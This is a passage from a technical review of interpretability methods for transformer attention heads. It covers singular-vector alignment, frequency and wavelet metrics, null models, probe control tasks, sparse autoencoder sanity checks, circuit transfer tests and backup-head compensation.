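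The singular vectors might reveal more than the singular values if they correspond to features, meaning directions in the residual stream that each represent a property of a token. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined when this happens, using a small artificial model whose features they could see directly. Each token was a 10-dimensional vector formed by adding some of 20 features. The model had to recover the features from the sum, and a single attention head had to attend to an earlier token when the current token contained one chosen feature and the earlier token contained another.

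After training, the query-key matrix had one large singular value. Its left singular vector matched the feature in the current token, and its right singular vector matched the feature in the earlier token. In a larger version with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, the singular vectors matched all 20 pairs.

Franco and colleagues also proved that, for a single pair, the match is exact if the features spread evenly over all directions. Otherwise the left singular vector is proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1}x$, where $x$ is the feature and $\Sigma_X$ describes how all the features in the current token spread. Suppose there are only two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head should respond to (1, 0). The formula gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with (1, 0) and is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so the second feature can't interfere. When the researchers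 made the features about as uneven as they estimated GPT-2's to be, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular directions should account for most of the score. They used a task called indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When Anna and Ben went to the park, Ben gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". For each relevant head in Pythia-160M, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token and split the difference into one part per singular direction.

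By the end of training, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the full difference. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the score spread over many directions. The small number therefore came from where the vectors pointed, which effective rank doesn't measure. The count can still be too low, because some directions contribute negative amounts. If three directions contribute 5, −3 and 1, the total is 3. The first direction alone exceeds that total, so the count is one even though the second direction also matters.

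The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. The two-by-two matrix shows how this can happen. If both tokens are (1, −0.8), they lie mostly along (1, −1), so the direction with singular value 1 contributes 1.62 to the score, while the direction with singular value 3 contributes only 0.06. A researcher who kept only the large singular values would discard nearly all of the score for this pair of tokens.

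These results come from heads that earlier work had already linked to the task, and some of those heads showed much less concentration than others. The count of directions also applies to only one pair of tokens at a time, so a head could use three directions on one prompt and three different ones on another, which would be a sign of several functions.

### Splitting one head into directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for several functions within a head by giving each singular direction in GPT-2 Small's attention heads and multilayer perceptrons its own gate. They trained the gates to suppress as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. Except in the query-key matrices, they replaced a suppressed direction's activations with those from an altered prompt, so the procedure resembles patching.

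The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. In the table, divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities moved, with 0 meaning no change.

| Task | Directions suppressed | Divergence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, gated model | Exact match with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
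| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | – | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is the strongest. On the year task, the gated model matched the full model's answer only a third of the time. Many years are correct, though, so a different answer can still be right. Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned gates preserved predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values.

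They then studied head 6 in layer 9, which earlier work had called a "name mover" because it attends to names and copies them. The first singular direction of its query-key matrix responded almost only to the first token of the text. The seventh separated people from actions, with values of 2.87 for "Jerry" and −4.33 for "went" in one sentence. The 28th responded to names, more strongly at their first mention. The researchers conclude that the head performs several independent computations. That may be right, but they inferred each direction's role from the tokens that had high values on it, and names had high values on both the seventh and the 28th. Those two directions could be parts of one function.

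The pronoun task gives better evidence, and it also shows that a large singular value can be misleading. The strongest value-output direction of one head in the last layer had a singular value of 22.07 and pointed towards words such as "her" and "she". Its average activation was 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so it barely distinguished them, and its gate closed almost completely. A direction in another head had a singular value of only 9.15, but its activation changed from −0.273 to 0.652 between the two sets of prompts, and its gate stayed fully open.

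Ahmad and colleagues tested the gender directions by setting each direction's activation to its average on prompts about the opposite gender. At normal strength, this turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". Reversing all the predictions both ways took five times the normal strength. These directions can therefore control pronouns, but pronoun scores don't measure whether other functions stay intact, as RAVEL's isolation score would.

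### Does a fixed share of heads specialise?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* measures the effective rank of a head's outputs rather than its weights. Xu runs the model on many prompts and puts the head's output for each prompt into one row of a matrix. The effective rank of this matrix is 1 if the head writes the same vector every time, and high if its output varies in many directions.

Xu used this measure to find heads that mattered for one function in a model with 51 million parameters. The model was trained on children's stories with occasional passages that mentioned a secret code and later asked for it. As it learned to retrieve the code, the effective rank of four first-layer heads rose from below 3 to between 21 and 25. Ablating these heads cut retrieval accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four other heads in the same layer left it at 85%. General validation loss rose from 1.71 to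 1.82 in the first case and 1.80 in the second, so the selected heads were only slightly more important outside retrieval. Models trained from other seeds relied on partly different heads.

The paper also makes the broader claim that 17–19% of heads have an identifiable specialised function, regardless of model size. To get this figure, Xu ranked the heads by effective rank over the course of training and examined only the top of the list. A head counted as specialised if it attended to one of six kinds of target, such as the previous token or the first token, at least 30 times as strongly as a uniform baseline.

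| Model | Heads in model | Heads examined | Heads counted | Share of all heads | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124M | 144 | 30 | 28 | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 30 | 27 | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80 | 65 | 16.9% | 20.8% |

The similar shares largely reflect the choice to examine 20.8% of the heads in every model. If Xu had examined the top 10%, the share could not have exceeded 10%. Xu also reports that at least 70% of all the heads in Pythia-410M meet the same threshold for attending to the first token, so applying the rule to every head would give a much higher share. The cut-off has some support, because the ranking bends at 16–21% of heads in each model. But the bend marks a change in how varied the outputs are, and heads below it may still do specialised work.

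A second count included every head that attended to the induction target more than a random baseline would predict. The share was 18.1% and 18.5% in the two Pythia models, but 25.8%, 4.7% and 27.3% in three larger models. Xu accepts that the share is not universal and limits the claim to similar models within one family. A share of 30% in a new architecture would not show that it is more specialised unless the researcher used the same cut-off and a comparable baseline.

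### The same task with different attention patterns

Recognising a familiar kind of head in a new model is also a poor guide to what the model depends on. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared four tasks in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE sends each token through only some of its multilayer perceptrons. For indirect object identification, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and mean-ablated them. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

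| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the repeated name (Ben) | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the correct name (Anna) | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. For the heads that attend to names, Xu repeated the ablation with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The average changes were between −11 and +3 points, so the choice of layer doesn't easily explain the largest effects in those two rows. OLMo's loss of 17 points is less convincing, because it also lost about 10 points on average with the random sets, and those results varied widely.

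Measuring only accuracy would also have missed an effect in OLMoE. Ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed how often the model chose the right name, but it cut the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

In another task, the prompt stated which city each of two people lived in, and the models had to name one person's city. Ablating the five Pythia heads whose attention patterns best fitted the task raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the cities.

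Xu tested one trained copy of each model, and Pythia's training data differed from that of the other two, so the differences may not be due to architecture. The experiments do show that counting previous-token heads, or any other single type, could favour one model simply because that model relies on such heads for the task. Researchers comparing two architectures need to use ablation to find the heads that matter in each, instead of looking in the new model for the roles they know from the old one.

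## Could the measurement itself produce the separation?

Every metric for attention heads gives a score even to a model that has learned nothing. A high score is evidence of learned separation only if it is higher than the score of a null model, a comparison case that lacks the claimed structure. Without that comparison, a researcher can attribute separation to the heads when the metric's formula produced it.

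Ruscio and colleagues took their frequency measurements on an untrained model as well as trained ones, which makes them a good test case. They present the results as evidence that heads learn to process text much as wavelets do. The objections below are inferences from the paper's formulas and tables, not findings from rerunning the experiments.

### The largest component is always at frequency zero

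Ruscio and colleagues take a higher frequency selectivity to mean sharper tuning, although the largest power, which the score compares with all the others, is always at frequency zero. The proof needs only the fact that no weight $b_t$ is negative:

$$\sqrt{P_k} = \Big|\sum_t b_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/n}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_t |b_t| \;=\; \sum_t b_t \;=\; \sqrt{P_0}$$

Each term in the first sum is an arrow of length $b_t$. At frequency zero all the arrows point the same way, so their lengths add up. At any other frequency they can point in different directions and partly cancel, so their sum is never longer than at frequency zero.

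The score then depends only on the total power at the other frequencies. Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, links that total to the squares of the weights. For a row of $n$ tokens, with $n$ even and no window or padding, it gives

$$S = \frac{2}{n\sum_t a_t^2 - 1 + P_{n/2}}$$

where $P_{n/2}$ is the power at the highest frequency and lies between 0 and 1. The sum of squares is 1 if the head attends to a single token and $1/n$ if it attends to all of them equally, so $S$ measures how broadly the head spreads its attention. The order of the tokens hardly matters. In a row of 512 tokens, a head that gives half its weight to each of two tokens scores 0.008 whether they are neighbours or 300 tokens apart.

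A head with perfectly periodic attention would even score lower than one with uniform attention. If a head puts a quarter of its weight on every second token in a row of eight, its selectivity is 1, while equal weights on all eight tokens give an infinite score. Subtracting the mean from the row before the transform would fix this, because it sets $P_0$ to zero and leaves the other powers unchanged. The periodic head then has all its power at one frequency, and the uniform head has no power at any frequency.

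Ruscio and colleagues mention a Hann window and zero padding, but not subtracting the mean. The window multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1 and padding only adds zeros, so the weights stay non-negative and the proof still holds. But both steps change the scale of the score. With a Hann window, a long row of equal weights scores 4 without padding, 1 if padding doubles the row's length, and 0.4 if padding quadruples it. The paper doesn't state the amount of padding, so we can't safely compare its averages, which run from 0.17 to 0.83, with those from another study.

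### What the untrained model scored

The researchers also followed one model, Pythia 6.9B, through its training. These are some of the values they report:

| Training step | Frequency selectivity | Spectral entropy | Power in the low band | Scale sensitivity (half length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.757 | 2.277 | 77.0% | 0.523 |
| 512 | 0.369 | 3.169 | 54.4% | 0.533 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 3.522 | 43.4% | 0.617 |
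| 5,000 | 0.294 | 3.381 | 48.6% | 0.742 |
| 143,000 | 0.454 | 3.010 | 59.7% | 0.740 |

Breadth of attention explains the selectivity numbers better than frequency tuning does. If selectivity measured frequency tuning, the model would have been most sharply tuned before training, and training would have removed 40% of that tuning. Untrained heads attend broadly because random initial weights usually produce small attention scores, which softmax turns into nearly equal weights. Training then narrows their attention and later broadens it somewhat.

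Ruscio and colleagues describe the heads at step 0 as undifferentiated, which fits this explanation. Yet they treat a similar average score in Mistral 7B (0.804) as a sign of mature, specialised processing. They also call the rise from 0.230 to 0.454 a specialisation phase, although it brings the score closer to its untrained value.

The low band has the same problem. The paper describes a 60–80% share in this band as part of the wavelet-like organisation of trained heads, but the untrained model was already at 77%, so low-frequency dominance doesn't require training. The fully trained model ended just below the range.

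Training did change the attention patterns a great deal, and the wide spread between heads in models such as Mistral 7B may still result from training. Untrained heads probably differ much less, but the checkpoint results can't confirm this because they are averages over heads.

### Results that hold for any signal

Another measure is the error left after converting each attention row into wavelet coefficients and back. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that a small error shows the model's positional strategies form a coherent, wavelet-like structure.

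We can't learn anything about the model from the reconstruction error, as the simplest wavelet shows. It replaces two neighbouring weights with half their sum and half their difference. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.5 and 0.4, and adding and subtracting those returns 0.9 and 0.1. The same steps recover any two numbers. The paper's wavelet, Daubechies-2, combines four neighbours at a time but is also exactly reversible, so it would reconstruct a row of random numbers just as well.

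The errors in the main table are between 1.16 and 1.41 parts in ten million, about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. In an earlier version of the paper, Ruscio and colleagues reported errors between 0.014 and 0.031, and said that the decline in error with model size was perhaps the strongest evidence for wavelet-like behaviour. That decline does not appear in the published results. A more informative test would keep only the largest tenth of the coefficients and compare the resulting error with the error for randomly shuffled rows.

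The paper's argument about an uncertainty principle is harder to assess. The paper compares spectral entropy $H_s$ with positional entropy $H_p$, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. The two were negatively correlated in every model, with correlations from −0.42 to −0.74 in the main comparison. The paper concludes that the models have learned to obey the uncertainty principle, under which a signal can't be sharply localised in both position and frequency.

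No row of weights can break that principle, whether or not a model has learned anything. With all $n$ frequencies counted and no window, a standard theorem gives

$$H_p + H_s \ge \ln n$$

The theorem applies to the squared weights after they are rescaled to sum to one, but squaring makes a row more concentrated, so the bound also holds for $H_p$ as the paper defines it. The three invented rows used earlier to illustrate the spectral measures show the effect. The row with all its weight on one token has a positional entropy of 0 and a spectral entropy of 1.61. Splitting the weight equally between two neighbours gives 0.69 and 1.22, and spreading it equally over all eight tokens gives 2.08 and 0. The two entropies have a correlation of −0.99 across these rows, even though no model produced them.

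The theorem rules out only rows in which both entropies are low. Both can be high when a head scatters its attention irregularly over many tokens, so a negative correlation is likely but not inevitable. Its strength might depend on what the model learned. The correlation at step 0 would help settle this, but the checkpoint table doesn't include it.

The sign of the correlation also changed between versions of the paper. The published version reports negative values, but the earlier version reported positive ones, from 0.225 to 0.657, for what appear to be the same seven models on text from a different dataset. The earlier version presented its values as evidence of increasingly sophisticated wavelet-like processing. The published version also presents its values as evidence of wavelet-like processing, and the correlation doesn't test that conclusion if either sign can support it.

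### Two problems with scale sensitivity

The claim that wavelet-like behaviour is unique to RoPE rests mainly on scale sensitivity, which is low if a head's attention pattern keeps its shape when the text is shorter. Ruscio and colleagues compared models with different position encodings. The table adds two Pythia models that use RoPE, taken from elsewhere in their paper.

| Model | Position encoding according to the paper | Scale sensitivity (half length) |
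|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | RoPE | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 | None | 0.141 |
| BERT-base | Absolute | 0.507 |
| Flan-T5-base | Relative bias | 0.627 |
| Pythia-160M | RoPE | 0.162 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 0.062 or 0.740 |

GPT-2 encodes position the same way BERT does, by learning one vector for each position and adding it to the token's vector. The two models scored 0.141 and 0.507 despite using the same kind of encoding, so something else must account for the gap. One candidate is that BERT's heads can attend to later tokens, while GPT-2's can't.

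Model size could explain much of the rest. Pythia-160M uses RoPE and is close to GPT-2 in size, yet its score of 0.162 is slightly worse than GPT-2's. The low value for RoPE in the comparison comes from a model with about 20 times as many parameters. A fair test would train models that differ only in position encoding.

A more basic problem is that the paper gives two very different values for Pythia 6.9B. Its checkpoint table lists 0.740 for the end of training, while its comparison of Pythia sizes lists 0.062 for the same model. Selectivity and spectral entropy also differ, but much less (0.454 against 0.561, and 3.010 against 2.764). The researchers don't explain the discrepancy. If 0.062 is right, the model keeps its patterns well when the text is shorter, but if 0.740 is right, it does this worse than BERT and T5, and worse than it did before training. The researchers draw both conclusions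 in different places, calling scale invariance a distinctive feature of RoPE but also saying that training makes the model's positional strategies more brittle.

Even a reliable measurement of low scale sensitivity might only mean that a head puts nearly all its weight on the first token. Its attention pattern would then keep the same shape at any text length, even though the head doesn't process the text at several scales. Many heads in large models attend strongly to the first token, so researchers should report scale sensitivity with and without those heads.

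### Null models for attention patterns

Different null models rule out different explanations. An untrained copy of the network shows what the architecture and the text produce without learning. But its small initial weights make attention unusually even, so it is useful to add a second network whose random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix. If a trained model differs from the first network but not from the second, the difference may be due only to larger weights.

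Shuffling the weights within a row keeps the breadth of attention the same but randomizes the arrangement. If a head splits its weight equally between two neighbouring tokens in a row of eight, 74% of its power is in the low band. The average low-band share across all 28 ways to place two equal weights in the row is 53%, so the arrangement accounts for 21 percentage points. If a head attends equally to all eight tokens, every shuffle gives the same row, with a low-band share of 100%, so the arrangement accounts for none of the share.

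Most heads would pass this test simply because they attend more to recent tokens. For a stricter comparison, the researcher generates synthetic rows whose weights decay smoothly with distance, setting the decay rate so that each row has the same positional entropy as the real head. If the real spectrum looks no different from the synthetic one, breadth and recency explain it.

A separate test is to shuffle the words in the input text. If the heads' spectra stay the same, they don't depend on sentence structure.

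Wavelet measures need another null model because they are supposed to add information about location. A phase-randomised surrogate keeps the power at every frequency but shifts each wave along the row by a random amount. If wavelet entropy is the same for the real row and its surrogates, it adds nothing to the ordinary spectrum. The surrogates can't test selectivity, band shares or spectral entropy, because those depend only on the powers, which the surrogates leave unchanged.

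Moving the waves in an attention row can make some weights negative, which no head could produce. If a row of eight tokens has all its weight on the first, reversing the fastest wave gives 0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and so on, with the same power spectrum. Researchers can avoid negative weights by using surrogates that rearrange the original weights to match the spectrum as closely as possible.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it tests |
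|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture and text | The pattern exists before learning |
| Random weights at the trained scale | Also the size of the weights | Larger weights produce the pattern |
| Shuffled row | The exact weights in the row | Breadth of attention produces it |
| Synthetic row with matched entropy | Breadth and a preference for recent tokens | Simple fading with distance produces it |
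| Shuffled text | The words, but not their order | The pattern doesn't need sentence structure |
| Phase-randomised row | Power at every frequency | The wavelet measure repeats the spectrum |

One random copy isn't enough for any of these comparisons, because null scores vary from copy to copy. With several hundred copies, a researcher can see how often a score as extreme as the real one occurs by chance. The number of heads also matters, because in a model with 1,024 heads, a threshold that random scores pass 5% of the time would select about 51 heads even if none had the claimed structure.

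### Control tasks for probes

Probes need their own control because a probe is itself a trained model. A high score may come from what the probe learned rather than from how the network represents the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes testing the same probe on labels with no linguistic meaning.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe for parts of speech. First, assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag. Then label the whole text with those tags, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. The measure is

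$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

High probe selectivity, which is unrelated to frequency selectivity, suggests that the network represents the property in a form the probe can read. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on irrelevant features. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy.

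*Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that the control has its own weakness. That paper's probe got 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Since each word always gets the same random tag, a representation that identifies the word contains everything needed to predict the tag. Good performance on the control may therefore reflect information in the network as well as memorisation by the probe.

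A control works best if it targets the specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes evidently detected something besides position.

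Probes on attention heads could use the same control. For example, subjects tend to come early in English sentences, so a head whose output encodes only position could appear to encode grammatical subjects. Shuffling the labels within each position would expose this.

### High scores on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistical methods found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has similar false findings, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

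*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, using examples of text that activated each feature, then used each description to predict which other words would activate that feature.

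The curves for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the gap between them was wider in the smaller models. A control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared stayed near chance. Networks with random weights at the trained scale resembled the trained network more closely than the original untrained network did, which is a good reason to use both the rescaled random networks and the untrained network as null models.

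A serious reply to this result, part of which Heap and colleagues make themselves, is that a random network still processes real text. If an activation is a sum of a few feature vectors, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few features in new directions. The autoencoder can find those features, and its descriptions of them may be accurate. For instance, one feature in a randomised network responded to the word "tasks". This structure is real, but it comes from the input rather than from anything the network learned.

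Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained network from the random ones with a better measure, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The researchers claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained network, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

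Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In their most successful baseline, the direction for each feature had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They compared it with fully trained autoencoders, mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Baseline near random directions | Fully trained |
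|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact and preserving others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These numbers make autoencoders look worse than they are. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves 36% of its squared length for training to set, so this baseline could learn a good deal. With completely fixed random directions, the RAVEL score for changing one fact fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version. Changing nothing scores 0.5. Learned directions therefore helped, though random ones did better than many people would expect.

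Their experiment with artificial data is more damaging. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Without the list of true features, a researcher would have judged all four equally good.

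Causal tests can fail similarly if they allow too much freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a method that looks for a mapping between a network's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm, then checks the match by intervening on the network. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, such a mapping always exists. In its experiments, the match improved as the mappings became more complex, even for networks that couldn't do the task.

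Ablating a head does not require fitting such a mapping, so it is less exposed to this problem. But searching hundreds of heads for the best few can also succeed by chance. Researchers should choose the heads on one set of prompts, measure the effect of ablating them on another, and compare it with the effect of ablating random heads from the same layers.

When researchers compare two architectures, they need an untrained baseline for each. Suppose a new design's separation score rises from 0.60 before training to 0.70 after, while an ordinary transformer's rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The new design has the higher final score, but most of its separation was present before training, which added only 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary transformer. That initial separation might still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to divide its work between heads.

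## Do components that look different compute different things?

Two parts of a model may do the same job even when a null model shows that training made them different. This problem often arises when researchers search a model for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. Finding one circuit with common words and a different one with rare words doesn't establish that the model has a separate mechanism for each. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such circuits reflect separate mechanisms and found little evidence that they do.

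### One copying task, 75 circuits

In the researchers' task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The correct next word is always the target, whichever words appear, so the researchers could change the words without changing the task.

They grouped words into four bands by how often each word occurs in the text used to train the Pythia models. Each band contained 703 lower-case words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in their natural proportions. "Frequency" here means how common a word is, not the Fourier spectrum of an attention pattern or the rotation speeds in RoPE.

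The researchers extracted the circuits with ACDC, a program that treats a model as a network of connections between attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. ACDC takes one connection at a time and replaces its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, which has random words in place of the repeated ones. If the output barely changes, ACDC removes the connection. The connections that remain are the circuit. They ran ACDC on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in five conditions, with three fresh samples of words for each model and condition, producing 75 circuits.

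The circuits appeared to be specialised. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, only 27% of connections appeared in all five conditions, compared with 74% in the smallest. Someone who compared only their structure could have reported that language models specialise by word frequency, and that larger models do so more.

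### The transfer test

In a transfer test, a researcher takes what they found under one condition and tries it under the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections that ACDC had found in only one condition, then measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the other four. If the added connections were specialised, they would raise accuracy mainly in their own condition.

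| Model | Rise in own condition | Average rise in the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

The added connections raised accuracy more than the same number of random connections, which raised it by only 0.01 to 0.03. But they helped nearly as much with words from other bands as with words from their own.

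The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. This difference would make sense if the model has several routes that work equally well, since ACDC may keep different ones in different runs. A necessary step can then be missing from the set shared by all five conditions, even though every circuit contains some version of it.

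Repeating the extraction within one band supports this explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet the circuits worked about as well on each other's test data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Of the connections that seemed specific to one condition, 87–93% appeared in only one of its three extractions. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also warns that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. A researcher who extracts one circuit per condition therefore can't tell a difference between conditions from variation between runs.

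### Swapping internal states

The study also used interchange interventions, a form of patching. This meant taking the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band, pasting it into a prompt from another band, and checking whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. At the layer where this worked best, it succeeded at least 94% of the time in the models above 70M. Success rates for swaps across bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

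This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it may seem. In three of the five models, the best layer was the last one, where the stream at that position may hold little besides the chosen answer. Two different routes to the answer would pass the test if both wrote it in the same form. The transfer test is more informative because it changes the routes themselves.

The models' predictions settled later for rare words (after 78–90% of the layers) than for common words (after 61–72%). The delay was nearly the same in the circuits as in the full models, so a model can process words differently without using separate circuits.

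### Whole components and single connections

Many studies test a circuit by keeping the selected components intact and ablating the rest. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B, but not the one from A to C. This component-level test keeps everything head A sends, including its signal to head C, whereas a connection-level test keeps only its signal to head B.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the connections common to all five conditions. Accuracy on the component-level test was higher than on the other by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. The component-level test can therefore make a very incomplete circuit look almost complete, because unselected connections account for much of the accuracy.

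Ablating a whole head is also a component-level test, and it suits the claim that a head affects few functions. But to show that a particular path between heads performs a function, researchers have to test that path with the heads' other connections ablated.

### Could the test have detected a real difference?

A transfer test that finds no specialisation is convincing only if it can detect specialisation where it exists. The researchers therefore built a positive control, a case with a known difference, by training ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy what followed it. After the other, it had to answer from a memorised table using only that token and ignore the rest of the prompt.

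In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the multilayer perceptrons did the reverse. So before extracting any circuits, the researchers knew that the two rules used different components.

Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules, where overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit. The transfer ratio was −6%, so connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect a large functional difference, at least in small models trained to have one. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the procedure would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained language model.

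Bayat Makou and colleagues also estimated the smallest difference that the main test could detect. Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, where 1 means every answer is correct. It did find advantages of 0.016 to 0.029. They attribute these to resampling, the ablation method they used, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation and was no longer statistically significant with mean ablation.

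The reported numbers support that explanation only weakly. With zero ablation, the added connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004 in the three largest models, so there was almost no effect to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, between 0.048 and 0.069, but the estimates were too noisy to be significant. The clearest support comes from Pythia-160M, where the connections raised accuracy by 0.127 in both cases under zero ablation. Word frequency may still have a small effect on the computation, but the transfer ratios make a separate mechanism for each band very unlikely.

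The study covers one family of models and one kind of variation in the input. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the transfer ratios were between 94% and 99% for the bands with matched word lengths, but circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently bigger. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at every position in the text at once, so it could miss two bands using the same connection at different positions. The researchers didn't test whether features inside a component specialise.

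Components that differ in structure sometimes also differ in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites this research but reports that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers need to run a transfer test for each new case.

### When ablation hides a head's role

A head may still do something even if ablating it changes little. *The Hydra Effect* compared how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model directly added to the score of the most likely token with how much that score changed after the layer was ablated. For most prompts and layers, the change after ablation was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should usually be larger because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

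In the paper's examples, later attention heads compensated for part of the loss, and some later multilayer perceptrons, which normally lowered the top token's score, lowered it less. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation can't be a learned response to dropout.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup heads can mask the effect of removing other heads in GPT-2 Small. On the indirect object task, three heads normally copy the correct name. Removing all three reduced that name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

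To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads. A head's score is the second effect minus the first. A head whose effect rises from 0.02 to 0.40 scores 0.38, while one with an effect of 0.50 both times scores 0, because it was already important in the intact model. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Its success rate fell to 40% when the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

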